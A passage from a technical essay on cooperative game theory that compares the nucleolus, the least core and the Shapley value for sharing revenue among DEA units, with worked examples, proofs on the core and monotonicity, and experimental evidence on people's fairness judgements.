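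Unit 2 gets almost exactly 1 because it would add 1 to the worth of either of two separate groups. Units 4 and 6 are worth 1.164 together, and units 1, 3, 5 and 7 are worth 3.075. Unit 6 gives unit 2 a perfect score in the first group, and units 1 and 7 do so in the second. If unit 2 got much less than 1, at least one of these groups would be worth more with unit 2 than the division gives them all. If it got more than 1, the other six would be better off without it. These alternatives are hypothetical, since the worths are only sums of ratings.

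### How the nucleolus settles the other payments

The usual way to compute the nucleolus is to solve a series of linear programs, which Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*, set out step by step. The first program makes the lowest satisfaction as high as possible. We then set aside the coalitions whose total payment can no longer change and repeat the process for the rest, until only one division is left. Applied to the first stage, this gives:

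| Step | Lowest satisfaction among the remaining coalitions | Coalitions that limit it | Payments settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | all except 2; {2,4,6}; {1,2,3,5,7} | unit 2: 0.996 |
| 2 | 0.032 | all except 1; all except 5; {1,2,5} | unit 1: 0.385; unit 5: 0.968 |
| 3 | 0.066 | all except 4; all except 6 | unit 4: 0.934; unit 6: 0.238 |
| 4 | 0.130 | all except 3; {2,3,4,6} | unit 3: 0.870; unit 7: 0.861 |

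Unit 7's payment comes last and depends on unit 3's. Unit 3 scores 1 if unit 7 is present, but only 0.744 in the coalition {2,3,4,6}. The nucleolus pays it 0.870, about halfway between the two, so unit 3 gives up 0.130 of its score. Unit 7 gets its own best score of 0.697, plus this 0.130 and another 0.034 from the other units.

The four efficient units show that the nucleolus does not reward efficiency as such. Units 2, 3, 4 and 5 all score 1 under their own best weights, and each also gets a 1 from at least one other unit:

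| Unit | Units that give it a score of 1 | Best score if any one of these left | Payment under the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 6 and 7 | 1 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 1 and 7 | 1 | 0.968 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.744 | 0.870 |

A unit gets less the more it depends on a single evaluator. Unit 3 is fully efficient but receives 9.33 of the revenue, barely more than the inefficient unit 7's 9.24. Unit 2 does best because it can get a perfect score from any of three units.

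### Kohlberg's test

Kohlberg's theorem lets us check whether a division is the nucleolus without solving the linear programs. Nguyen (2016), in *Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus*, presents it as a procedure. We collect the coalitions with the lowest satisfaction and check that they are balanced, meaning that they can fill every player's time exactly. We then add the coalitions with the next-lowest satisfaction and check again, repeating until we have included every coalition. The division is the nucleolus if it passes every check.

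The three coalitions with the lowest satisfaction form a balanced set, because each unit can spend half its time in each of its two coalitions. In a balanced set, any transfer that raises one coalition's satisfaction must lower another's.

The coalitions {4,6} and {1,3,5,7} have the next-lowest satisfaction, 0.0087. Adding them keeps the set balanced, because {4,6} and {1,2,3,5,7} together contain each of the seven units exactly once, as do {1,3,5,7} and {2,4,6}. The nucleolus also passes the later checks.

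Under secondary allocation, the division that Wang and colleagues report for the least core pays 10.89 to unit 7. Apart from rounding, {2,3,4,6} also has the lowest satisfaction in this division. If we move a little money from unit 7 to unit 3, this coalition gains. No other coalition with the lowest satisfaction loses, because all those that include unit 7 also include unit 3. The set of lowest-satisfaction coalitions is therefore not balanced, and the division fails the test at the first check.

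A division can also fail at a later stage. In Nguyen's example, three players are worth 1 each alone, the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 7, 4 and 5, and all three players together are worth 12. Every division in the least core pays player 3 exactly 3 and player 1 between 3 and 5. At (4.5, 4.5, 3), the coalitions with the lowest satisfaction are {1,2} and {3}, which are balanced. Only {2,3} has the next-lowest satisfaction, and moving money from player 1 to player 2 would raise it without lowering the satisfaction of {1,2} or {3}. At the nucleolus, (4, 5, 3), three coalitions tie for the next-lowest satisfaction, and together with {1,2} and {3} they are balanced.

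### The same reversal in the least core

Wang and colleagues attribute unit 7's larger payment to the Shapley value, but one of their own least-core results shows the same reversal:

| Published result | Unit 2 | Unit 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Least core, direct allocation | 10.72 | 8.13 |
| Least core, secondary allocation | 10.68 | 10.89 |
| Nucleolus, both procedures | 10.68 | 9.24 |

Under secondary allocation, every division in the least core gives 10.68 to unit 2 and between 7.29 and 10.89 to unit 7. Unit 7 gets the least when units 1, 3 and 5 each get as much as the least core allows. The published division is at the high end of unit 7's range. Unit 2 gets more than unit 7 in most of this range, but the least core also allows the opposite order.

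Under direct allocation, the least core is larger. The two stages' worths add up to exactly 100, so the lowest satisfaction cannot exceed 0, as in the earlier example with two separate pairs. The least core is therefore the same as the core. Unit 7 can get between 7.06 and 11.03, and unit 2 between 10.59 and 10.72.

This also explains why unit 7's published payment rises from 8.13 to 10.89 between the two procedures. A linear program may have many equally good solutions, but the software usually returns only one. Under direct allocation, it returned a division that gives unit 3 its full score of 1 and unit 1 only the 0.316 it would score without unit 7. Under secondary allocation, it returned a division that gives unit 3 only the 0.744 it would score without unit 7. Direct allocation allows both divisions of the first stage's revenue.

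Wang and colleagues conclude from the differences between the two procedures that the nucleolus is more stable than the least core. But the least core comparison is between two divisions chosen from large sets, and a different solver might have returned the same division both times.

Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, show how arbitrary such a choice can be. They use the least core to explain the output of machine-learning models, where the players are features or training examples. In their six-player example, four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two "distractors" add 5 each. The useful players also earn a bonus of 60, but only when all four are present and both distractors are absent. The solver's least-core division gives one distractor 5 and the other −25, although the two are interchangeable.

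The same problem has led to errors in published values of the nucleolus. In *Common mistakes in computing the nucleolus*, Guajardo and Jörnsten (2015) discuss five mistaken examples from journals and identify overlooking multiple solutions as a crucial source of such mistakes. Someone who treats the first solution of one program as the only one may fix payments that the next program should still be able to change.

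### A proof that the core is not empty

Wang and colleagues also give a proof that their games always have a non-empty core. They show that the units' individual worths sum to no more than the total revenue, so some division gives each unit at least what it is worth alone. But a division is in the core only if every coalition, not just every single unit, gets at least its own worth.

*The Core*, a tutorial for the shapiq software library, gives a game that shows the gap. Alice, Bob and Charlie write a paper that wins a $500 prize. Alice and Bob could have won $500 without Charlie, Alice and Charlie could have won $400, and Bob and Charlie $350. Nobody could have won anything alone, so any split without negative payments gives each author at least what they could have won alone. The game is also superadditive, the other property that the proof uses. But giving every pair at least what it could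 have won would take $625, half the pairs' total of $1,250, because each author belongs to two pairs. The prize is only $500, so the core is empty.

The conclusion about the revenue-sharing games is nevertheless correct and has a short proof. Suppose each unit receives the best score that any other unit in the game gives it. These payments add up to exactly the worth of the grand coalition.

In a coalition of two or more units, each member's score is the best it can get from the other members, which cannot be higher than the best it can get from anyone in the game. A lone unit is worth either 0 or the lowest score it gets from others, depending on the procedure, and neither is higher than its best score. Every coalition therefore gets at least its worth, so the division is in the core.

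This division pays 10.72 to unit 2 and about 7.48 to unit 7. It pays nothing for raising other units' scores, so a core division need not include such a payment. If one unit dominates another in inputs and outputs, the division pays it at least as much as the other, because its best score is at least as high. Every game of this kind therefore has at least one core division without a reversal. The nucleolus is also in the core but can produce a reversal. It pays unit 7 more than unit 2 when units 2, 3 and 7 are the only players.

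Superadditivity is enough to ensure that the nucleolus exists. The proof therefore matters less for the nucleolus than Wang and colleagues suggest when they say that a non-empty core confirms its existence.

### Choosing one division from the least core

Paying people according to the least core requires a rule for choosing one of its divisions. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) calls such a rule a selector, and the nucleolus is one example.

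Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, use another selector, the egalitarian least core. It chooses the least-core division with the smallest sum of squared payments, which makes the payments as equal as the least core allows. In the first stage, it pays unit 7 about 9.43 under both procedures, and unit 2 about 10.59 under direct allocation and 10.68 under secondary allocation. Unit 2 is paid more than unit 7 under both selectors, but under direct allocation its lead is smaller with the egalitarian least core than with the nucleolus.

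The egalitarian least core treats interchangeable players equally, so it avoids giving identical distractors different values, such as the 5 and −25. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that it also has most of the Shapley value's other standard properties, but not linearity.

The egalitarian least-core division, the one with the smallest sum of squared payments, never pays a more desirable player less than a less desirable one. If a least-core division did so, swapping the two players' payments would give another least-core division with the same sum of squares. Averaging the two would give a least-core division with a smaller sum, so the original could not have been the egalitarian one.

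However, the egalitarian least core can pay a strictly more desirable player the same as a less desirable one. In the four-player example with two separate pairs, it pays everyone 0.5, whereas the nucleolus pays 0.6 to player 1 and 0.4 to player 2. In the game with the two distractors, the egalitarian least core pays each of the four useful players 17.5, whereas the nucleolus pays them 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5, rising with what they add. Both pay each distractor −10.

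In *On the computation of the nucleolus of cooperative games*, Faigle, Kern and Kuipers offer a third possibility, a least-core division that also meets the kernel's condition for every pair of players. Their method is efficient whenever we can quickly find the coalition with the lowest satisfaction under any given division. It returns the nucleolus if only one core division meets the kernel's condition.

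### The cost of computing the nucleolus

The main argument for a simpler selector is that the nucleolus is hard to compute in large games. The number of coalitions roughly doubles with each new player, and every linear program may need a constraint for each coalition. Solymosi (2019) notes that at most 2n − 2 coalitions determine the nucleolus of an n-player game, which is 12 for seven players. The ten coalitions in the table of steps are enough for the first stage. But finding the right coalitions generally takes as much work as computing the nucleolus itself.

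Sampling coalitions at random is much more useful for approximating the least core than the nucleolus. Yan and Procaccia prove that a moderate sample is enough to find a division that, with high probability, meets the least core's requirement for most coalitions. For a similar approximation of the nucleolus, the number of coalitions needed can grow exponentially with the number of players.

Kera and colleagues instead keep all the coalitions and replace the largest shortfall with a smooth average that gives the most weight to the worst-off coalitions. As the weight on those coalitions increases, the resulting division approaches the nucleolus. On games with 16 players, their method took about 5 seconds. The usual series of linear programs reached the 60-minute limit in half of the runs and took about 36 minutes on average in the rest.

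Other researchers use the structure of particular games to compute the nucleolus. Lu and colleagues study networks in which players own some of the links and anyone can use the rest, and a coalition is worth the largest flow it can send. They give an algorithm that finds the nucleolus in time polynomial in the size of the network, even when the core is empty. Liu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *The Core and the Nucleolus of S-T Transversal Games*, do the same for another kind of network game, but only when the core is not empty.

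The revenue-sharing example needs none of these methods because its first stage has only 126 coalitions, excluding the empty one and the whole stage. An ordinary computer can find the exact nucleolus almost instantly, so there is little reason to report whichever least-core division the solver happens to return instead.

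## Whether contribution and satisfaction are opposed

Wang and colleagues prefer the nucleolus because, they say, the Shapley value is based only on what units contribute, while the nucleolus is based on how satisfied the participants are. This matches the usual definitions of the two rules. But we can also define the Shapley value entirely by the satisfaction of coalitions, without marginal contributions.

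### The Shapley value as a least-squares rule

Take any division x of v(N). Square the satisfaction of every coalition except N, divide each square by a number that depends on the coalition's size s, and add up the results:

Σ [x(S) − v(S)]² / C(n − 2, s − 1)

Here C(n − 2, s − 1) is the number of ways to choose s − 1 players out of n − 2. The Shapley value is the division that minimizes this sum. Abraham Charnes, who helped introduce DEA, proved this with several co-authors in 1988. Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo placed the result in a larger family of least-squares rules in 1998.

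In the three-player game with pairs worth 20, 30 and 40, all the divisors are 1. The satisfactions under the Shapley value are 9, 14, 19, 3, −2 and −7, and their squares add up to 700. The satisfactions under the nucleolus are 4, 14, 24, −2, −2 and −2, and their squares add up to 800.

A large surplus can reasonably count as heavily as a large shortfall, because the satisfactions of all coalitions of one size have the same total under every division of v(N). This total is fixed because each player belongs to the same number of those coalitions. In the example, all six satisfactions always add up to 36. A smaller sum of squares therefore means that the satisfactions are closer together.

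The proof uses the formula for the gap between two Shapley payments. A small transfer from player j to player i affects only the coalitions that contain exactly one of them. At the minimum, the weighted satisfactions of the coalitions with i but not j must add up to the same amount as those of the coalitions with j but not i, since otherwise a transfer could reduce the sum of squares. For any coalition S that contains neither player, the satisfactions of S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} differ by

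(xᵢ − xⱼ) − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

There are C(n − 2, s) such coalitions S of size s, which is also the divisor for S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}. The weighted sum therefore averages these differences within each size and adds up the averages. It is zero exactly when

(n − 1)(xᵢ − xⱼ) = A₀ + A₁ + … + Aₙ₋₂,

where Aₛ is again i's average lead over j with s partners. This is the same gap as under the Shapley value. Since the gaps and the total determine every payment, the two divisions are the same.

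### Equal satisfaction for players

Kobayashi (2021), in *A Characterization of the Shapley Value based on "Equal Excess"*, turns this condition into a statement about individual players. For each player, we add up the satisfactions of all the coalitions that the player belongs to, except N, with the same weights as before. The Shapley value is the only rule that makes this total equal for all players in every game. In the running example:

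| Player | Total under the Shapley value | Total under the nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 + 3 − 2 = 10 | 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 2 | 14 + 3 − 7 = 10 | 14 − 2 − 2 = 10 |
| 3 | 19 − 2 − 7 = 10 | 24 − 2 − 2 = 20 |

The three totals add up to 30 under every division, so making them equal also maximises the lowest. Kobayashi concludes that both rules favour the least advantaged, the nucleolus among coalitions and the Shapley value among players.

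This depends on a generous measure of satisfaction that lets a player's surplus in one coalition offset a shortfall in another. Player 2's total of 10 includes a surplus of 14 over a solo worth of 0, but that surplus would not stop players 2 and 3 from leaving together if they could earn 7 more as a pair. The result also depends on the weights, because other weights would make a different rule equalise the totals. The weights used here are at least simple to interpret, since they count every coalition size equally when we compare two players.

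The nucleolus also depends on contribution. *Nucleoli as maximizers of collective satisfaction functions* (Sudhölter and Peleg, 1998) shows that every division in a set that includes the nucleolus pays each player between the player's smallest and largest marginal contributions. When a game has a core, the nucleolus never pays a player more than the player adds to the grand coalition. If it did, the other players would together get less than their coalition is worth.

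### The average coalition and the worst-off coalition

The Shapley value and the nucleolus use the same worths and both respond to contribution and satisfaction, but they differ in how they trade one coalition's satisfaction against another's. The Shapley value leaves the pair {2,3} with a shortfall of 7 because this brings the satisfactions closer together overall. The nucleolus raises the lowest satisfaction first, however much this lowers the satisfaction of coalitions that are better off.

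Michael Maschler, who helped develop the theory of the nucleolus, questioned this strict priority in 1992. He asked whether a division that gives a few coalitions the smallest possible shortfall is really more stable than one that gives them a slightly larger shortfall but leaves many other coalitions much better off. "It is the lexicographic order that is hard to motivate," he wrote, meaning the rule of comparing the lowest entries first.

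Sudhölter and Peleg respond with a test that economists use for income inequality. One division dominates another if its lowest satisfaction, the sum of its two lowest, the sum of its three lowest, and so on are all at least as high as the other's, and at least one is higher. No division dominates the nucleolus, but some can dominate the Shapley value.

In their example, the coalitions {4}, {3,4}, {2,3}, {1,3,4} and the grand coalition are worth 12, and all others are worth 0. The Shapley value is (1, −1, 5, 7). Moving 1 from player 4 to player 3 raises the lowest satisfaction, that of {2,3}, from −8 to −7, and lowers the next lowest, that of {4}, from −5 to −6. The new division dominates the Shapley value. The Shapley value still has the lower least-squares sum because, with four players, the sum gives a pair half the weight of a single player.

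The game is artificial, since player 4 is worth 12 alone but 0 with player 2. It still shows that the Shapley value does not give every coalition's satisfaction the same weight. Anyone who cares about satisfaction and sees no reason to count pairs less than single players has a real argument against the Shapley value.

### Which players each rule favours

Dehez and Pacini (2025) compare the two rules across all superadditive three-player games in which cooperation produces a gain. They normalise each game by subtracting what the players could earn alone and dividing by the gain from cooperation, so that each player is worth 0 alone and the grand coalition is worth 1. They number the players so that the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth a, b and c, with a ≤ b ≤ c, which makes player 1 the weakest and player 3 the strongest.

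The Shapley value pays player 1 (a + b)/6 + (1 − c)/3, and the formulas for the other two have the same form. The nucleolus has five formulas, depending on how strong the pairs are:

| Condition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ≤ 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 ≤ c ≤ 1 − 2b | (1 − c)/2 | (1 + c)/4 | (1 + c)/4 |
| 1 − 2b ≤ c ≤ 1 − 2a | (1 − c)/2 | (1 − b)/2 | (b + c)/2 |
| c ≥ 1 − 2a and c ≥ 2(a + b) − 1 | (1 − c)/2 | (1 + c − 2b + 2a)/4 | (1 + c + 2b − 2a)/4 |
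| c ≤ 2(a + b) − 1 | (1 + a + b − 2c)/3 | (1 + a + c − 2b)/3 | (1 + b + c − 2a)/3 |

In the first row, the pairs are worth too little to affect the result, so the players split the gain equally. In the next three rows, player 1 and the pair {2,3} each get the same amount above their worth. In the last row, all three pairs have the same satisfaction. The running example is in this row, and multiplying the formulas by 42 gives its nucleolus of (4, 14, 24).

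The two rules agree only if all three pairs are worth the same or if a + b + c = 1. Grabisch's game with a grand coalition worth 24 meets the second condition, because its pairs are worth 0, 1/3 and 2/3 after normalisation. Both rules divide it as (6, 8, 10). But the probability that the rules agree on a game drawn at random is zero.

When a + b + c is below 1, the weakest player gets more under the nucleolus than under the Shapley value, and the strongest gets less. When the sum is above 1, the reverse is true. If all values of a, b and c are equally likely, the sum exceeds 1 in five games out of six (the 83% that Dehez and Pacini report), so the weakest player usually does better under the Shapley value. The nucleolus gives priority to the worst-off coalition, which is often a pair of strong players, and the weakest player may get less as a result, as player 1 does in the running example.

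No such simple pattern holds for the middle player. In simulations, the Shapley value favours player 2 in about half of the games in the second row of the table and about two thirds of those in the fourth.

Despite these differences, both rules rank the players in the same order in every normalised game. When three players are each worth 0 alone, any two of them can differ only in what each earns with the third, so one is always at least as desirable as the other.

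If we add back what the players can earn alone, the two rules may rank the players differently. Suppose player 1 in the running example brings an extra 7 to every coalition, including when alone. Both rules then pay player 1 an extra 7, giving (16, 14, 19) under the Shapley value and (11, 14, 24) under the nucleolus, so only the Shapley value pays player 1 more than player 2. Player 1 is worth more alone (7 against 0), but player 2 is worth more with player 3 (40 against 37), so neither is at least as desirable as the other, as with units 2 and 7.

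### When the Shapley value is in the core

The choice between the rules would be less pressing if the Shapley value were usually stable too. For three players, Dehez and Pacini (2024), in *A note on the relation between the Shapley value and the core*, show that it lies in the core exactly when

c ≤ 1 − (a + b)/4.

Only the strongest pair matters, because if it has no objection to the Shapley value, neither do the other two pairs. In one example, the players are worth 25, 15 and 20 alone, and the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 40, 69 and 66. The core is non-empty if the grand coalition is worth at least 91, the Shapley value is in the core if it is worth at least 97, and the game is convex if it is worth at least 115. If all normalised games with a non-empty core are equally likely, the Shapley value is in the core in 64% of them, but only 30% are convex.

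Shapley proved in 1971 that his value lies in the core of every convex game, whatever the number of players. Suppose the players arrive in some order and each collects what it adds. Outsiders may arrive before some members of a coalition S, but in a convex game this never reduces what those members add, so the members of S together collect at least v(S). Every order of arrival therefore gives a division in the core, and so does the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

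In the revenue-sharing example, the Shapley value lies outside the core because units 2, 4 and 6 together get 22.1, which is less than their worth of 23.2 as a coalition. However, these worths are only sums of ratings, so the shortfall does not by itself give the three units a reason to leave.

### Where groups can leave

If towns share a water system, a division of its cost outside the core gives some of them a reason to build their own, because they could do so for less than they are charged. The nucleolus and the least core then have a strong practical advantage. If the members cannot leave, or would earn nothing by leaving, a shortfall means only that some of them receive less than they would in a hypothetical alternative. The Shapley value is then easier to justify, because it is meant to divide credit for what the members have already produced together.

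Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, choose the least core for paying creators whose material an AI system uses. If a chatbot answers a question using several web pages, the value of any group of those pages is the reward the answer would have earned had the chatbot used only that group. They argue that the least core minimises the incentive for any group of creators to withdraw, whereas the Shapley value generally does not. Like Yan and Procaccia, they use the egalitarian least core to choose a single division.

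Suppose one page answers the question by itself, two others answer it only together, and a correct answer is worth 1. The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the complete page and 1/6 to each partial page, so the pair gets 1/3 in total, which is 2/3 less than it is worth. The rule Harris and colleagues chose gives 1/2 to the complete page and 1/4 to each partial page, so the complete page and the pair each get 1/2 less than what each is worth on its own.

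They tested their method on questions with sets of 10 or 32 documents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model attempted to answer each question from different subsets of the documents and graded the answers. With 32 documents, a version of their method that samples coalitions at random did about as well as an earlier sampling method, with 3 to 17 times fewer calls to the model. But the divisions it found were far from stable. For 99% of the test coalitions, the shortfall was at most about 0.64 of the total reward on one dataset and 0.47 on the other.

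These experiments show that the least core can be approximated with little computation, but they do not show that creators would be more willing to take part. The argument about incentives also depends on the assumption that a group that withdraws could obtain its worth elsewhere. Creators who leave an AI company take their pages, but not its model or users. The case for the least core is therefore stronger when a rival company would pay them for the same material.

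### Whether players would agree to arrive early

Paying players what they add as they arrive one by one raises a different problem of stability. If two people earn nothing alone and 20 together, the first to arrive gets nothing and the second gets 20, so each would rather wait for the other. Lim (2026), in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths*, studies this with a model in which one randomly chosen outsider at a time can join at once or let another randomly chosen outsider go first, though everyone must join eventually. A payment scheme is fully voluntary if it is always best to join at once.

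In convex games, a player's contribution grows with the group, so a player can gain by joining later. Lim proves that paying players their contributions as they arrive is fully voluntary in a convex game only if each player adds the same amount to every coalition. The Shapley division is in the core of every convex game, but if any player's contribution varies between coalitions, the arrival process that produces the division is not fully voluntary.

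This can be fixed without changing the division. In the two-person example, the second person to arrive can pass 10 to the first, so that both get 10 in either order. Lim shows that a suitable schedule of payments can deliver any division of v(N), as long as players may sometimes have to pay. The problem therefore comes from paying people on arrival, not from the Shapley value itself.

However, restrictions on the schedule can affect the final division. Suppose the players already present must split equally whatever part of a newcomer's contribution the newcomer does not keep. Among the fully voluntary schedules of this kind, Lim selects the one closest to paying newcomers their contributions on arrival. If players 1 and 2 produce 1 together and player 3 adds nothing, this schedule pays the three players 11/24, 11/24 and 1/12, respectively. Player 3 is paid for joining promptly, so players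 1 and 2 together get 1/12 less than they could earn alone. They therefore have a reason to leave as a pair, even though the schedule makes each player willing to join.

### What impartial people choose

Wang and colleagues also appeal to "intuitive expectations" about who should get more. De Clippel and Rozen (2020) provide some evidence on these expectations in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*. They asked people to divide money among three others. The people deciding received a fixed payment for each decision, so they had no stake in the result.

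In the first version of the experiment, three recipients answered quiz questions to earn objects, such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel, that had value only when combined with the others' objects. In each of seven games, the deciders saw what each pair and all three recipients could earn together, and divided the total. At the end, the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision. In the second version, they assigned the objects at random, and in the third they described three hypothetical musicians who could perform as duos or as a trio.

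Most people took the pairs into account but stayed closer to an equal split than either rule. In the quiz version, a mix of about 37% Shapley value and 63% equal split explained more than 97% of the variation in average choices. In the game with pairs worth $80, $60 and $40 and a total of $90, the two rules and the mix give:

| | Recipient 1 | Recipient 2 | Recipient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30 | 30 | 30 |
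| Shapley value | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Nucleolus | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Mix with 37% Shapley value | 33.70 | 30 | 26.30 |

The results were very similar when the objects were assigned at random. With the musicians, the weight on the Shapley value was about one and a half times as large, at roughly 55%. De Clippel and Rozen also found that the mix described 93% of individuals better than the nucleolus or a third rule based on equality.

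This comparison favours the mix, because its weight can be adjusted and the nucleolus has no such weight. The choice of games also makes the rules hard to distinguish. In all seven, the Shapley value lies on the straight line from the equal split to the nucleolus, and in four of them it is exactly halfway. In those four, a person who puts 37% of the weight on the Shapley value and the rest on an equal split makes the same choice as one who puts 18.5% on the nucleolus and the rest on an equal split, so the two can be distinguished only by comparing choices across games.

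No recipient in these games could earn anything alone. *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (d'Eon and Larson, 2020) used games in which some could. In two online experiments, with 75 and 74 participants after excluding careless answers, people divided 60 pieces of gold among three fictional players of a video game. The mix of Shapley value and equal split no longer fitted well. Even a more flexible family of rules, with an allowance of 10 gold pieces for error, described only 40% of participants, and most of those always split equally.

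The participants gave much more weight than the Shapley value does to what players could earn alone. In one game, A and B can each earn 10 alone, while C can earn nothing. A and B earn 30 together, A and C earn 40, and B and C earn 10. B earns more alone than C does, but C earns more with A, and these advantages cancel out, so the Shapley value gives B and C 15 each, as does the nucleolus. But in this game and five similar ones, most answers lay between an equal split and one that gave A and B 30 each and C nothing, so people who departed from equality usually favoured B over C.

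Both studies also found that people pay null players, who add nothing to any coalition. In d'Eon and Larson's second experiment, only 11% of divisions gave a null player nothing. Divisions satisfied desirability much more often. A more desirable player received at least as much as a less desirable one in 89.0% of divisions in the first experiment and 95.6% in the second. These figures include many equal splits, which always satisfy desirability.

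Neither study tests the expectation that Wang and colleagues describe, because participants saw only what coalitions could earn, not how much input anyone used. But the game with B and C resembles secondary allocation, where unit 2 is worth more alone and unit 7 is worth more with most partners. The Shapley value pays the two units almost the same in that allocation. If people judged the units as they judged B and C, many would want unit 2 to get more, even without knowing that it is more efficient.

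## Whether better performance can lower a player's pay

The complaint about units 2 and 7 compares two members of the same game. We can also compare one member's pay before and after its performance improves. The pay should not fall, since otherwise the member has a reason to hold back.

### Unit 7 improves and earns less

Suppose unit 7 cuts its three inputs from 47, 45 and 50 to unit 2's 40, 12 and 33, and still makes 49 units of output. The two units are then identical. The other units keep their old weights, because any weights that kept unit 2's score at or below 1 already kept unit 7's there too. We can therefore recalculate the payments under direct allocation from the scores that Wang and colleagues published:

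| Payment to unit 7 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 10.03 | 9.62 |
| Nucleolus | 9.24 | 10.76 |

Under the Shapley value, unit 7's payment for its own scores rises from 6.04 to 8.96, but its payment for raising other units' scores falls from 3.99 to 0.65. The second payment falls because the aggressive rule now assigns harsh weights to unit 7, as it does to unit 2.

The nucleolus pays units 2 and 7 exactly 1 each, in score units. They give each other perfect scores, so the pair is worth 2, and neither adds more than 1 to the grand coalition. Every division in the core must therefore pay each of them 1.

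The loss under the Shapley value has the same cause as the original reversal. Unit 7 became more efficient, but its contribution to some coalitions fell. With unit 3 as its only partner, for instance, it used to add 1.653 and now adds 0.988. To test the rules separately from the design of this game, we have to define better performance in terms of coalition worths.

### Three conditions

The literature uses three main conditions, which differ in what has to improve:

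- Aggregate monotonicity: if only v(N) rises, no player's pay falls.
- Coalitional monotonicity: if one coalition's worth rises and all other worths stay the same, no member of that coalition gets less.
- Strong monotonicity: if each of a player's marginal contributions rises or stays the same, that player's pay does not fall, whatever else changes in the game.

Strong monotonicity implies the other two conditions. When only the worth of a coalition S rises, each member adds more to the rest of S and as much as before to every other group, so under strong monotonicity no member's pay can fall. Aggregate monotonicity is the special case in which S is the grand coalition.

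The Shapley value meets all three because it is an average of a player's marginal contributions, and an average cannot fall if none of its terms falls. If only v(N) rises, the Shapley value splits the increase equally among the players.

H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule that is strongly monotonic. He did not need to assume additivity or the null player condition. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) describes strong monotonicity as a commonly cited reason for the rule's wide use.

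The proof uses the unanimity games from Shapley's argument. Under strong monotonicity, a player with the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same pay in both, because its pay cannot be lower in either. A player outside a team adds nothing in that team's unanimity game, so we can delete that piece of the overall game without changing the player's pay.

In the running example, the pieces are 20 for {1,2}, 30 for {1,3}, 40 for {2,3} and −48 for all three players. To find player 1's pay, we delete the piece for {2,3}, which leaves a total of 2 to divide. We then work out what the other two get in this smaller game:

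- Player 2 is outside {1,3}, so we can delete that piece too, which leaves 20 − 48 = −28. Player 3 is outside {1,2} and gets the same as if only the −48 existed, which is −16. Players 1 and 2 are interchangeable and split the other −12, so player 2 gets −6.
- The same steps for player 3, with {1,2} deleted instead of {1,3}, give −1.

Player 1 gets the rest, 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, which is its Shapley value. In any game, such deletions determine the pay of every player who is left out of at least one team. Players who belong to every team are interchangeable, so they split the remainder equally.

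Strong monotonicity is a demanding condition because it makes a player's pay depend only on that player's own contributions. Basteck and Huettner suggest caution about this when the total, v(N), changes dramatically. Under a weaker condition, a player's pay cannot fall if neither the player's contributions nor v(N) falls. Casajus and Huettner proved in 2014 that, except in two-player games, the efficient and symmetric rules that meet this weaker condition are exactly the mixes of the Shapley value and an equal split. De Clippel and Rozen used such a mix to describe how impartial people divided money.

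### How the nucleolus fails

In the running example, the nucleolus violated strong monotonicity when it cut player 1's pay from 4 to 1 after players 2 and 3 found a way to earn 10 more together. If player 1 also starts adding 1 more to every coalition it joins, the nucleolus pays it 2, half its original pay. The Shapley value raises its pay from 9 to 10.

Nimrod Megiddo showed in 1974, with a nine-player game, that the nucleolus fails even aggregate monotonicity. In one version of the game, the worths are:

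- 3 for {1,2,3}, for {7,8,9}, and for each of the six pairs that join player 1, 2 or 3 with player 4 or 5
- 6 for {4,5,6}, {1,2,3,6,7}, {1,2,3,6,8} and {1,2,3,6,9}
- 12 for all nine players

Any other coalition is worth the most its members can earn by splitting into these groups. Under the nucleolus, players 4, 5 and 6 get 2 each and the other six players get 1 each, so each of the twelve smaller groups on the list receives exactly its worth.

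Now let v(N) rise to 13. Each player belongs to exactly one of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}, so these groups share the extra 1 and the lowest satisfaction cannot exceed 1/3. The nucleolus gives each of the twelve groups 1/3 more. Players 1, 2 and 3 therefore get 1/9 more each. For {1,4} to gain 1/3, player 4 must get 2/9 more, and so must player 5. These two players gain 4/9 in total, but {4,5,6} gains only 1/3, so player 6 loses 1/9.

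### Why every core rule fails

Young's 1985 paper also shows that the problem goes beyond the nucleolus. With five or more players, no rule that always picks a division in the core, when there is one, can be coalitionally monotonic. His example has five players and these worths:

| Coalition | Worth before | Worth after |
|---|---|---|
| {3,5} | 3 | 3 |
| {1,2,3} | 3 | 3 |
| {1,3,4} | 9 | 9 |
| {2,4,5} | 9 | 9 |
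| {1,2,4,5} | 9 | 12 |
| All five players | 11 | 12 |

Any other coalition is worth as much as the best listed coalition inside it, or 0 if it contains none. Each player belongs to three of the five smaller coalitions, so the payments to these coalitions add up to 3 × 11 = 33. Their worths also add up to 33, so a core division must give each of these five coalitions exactly its worth. Only (0, 1, 2, 7, 1) does this. After the change, both sums are 36, and the only core division is (3, 0, 0, 6, 3).

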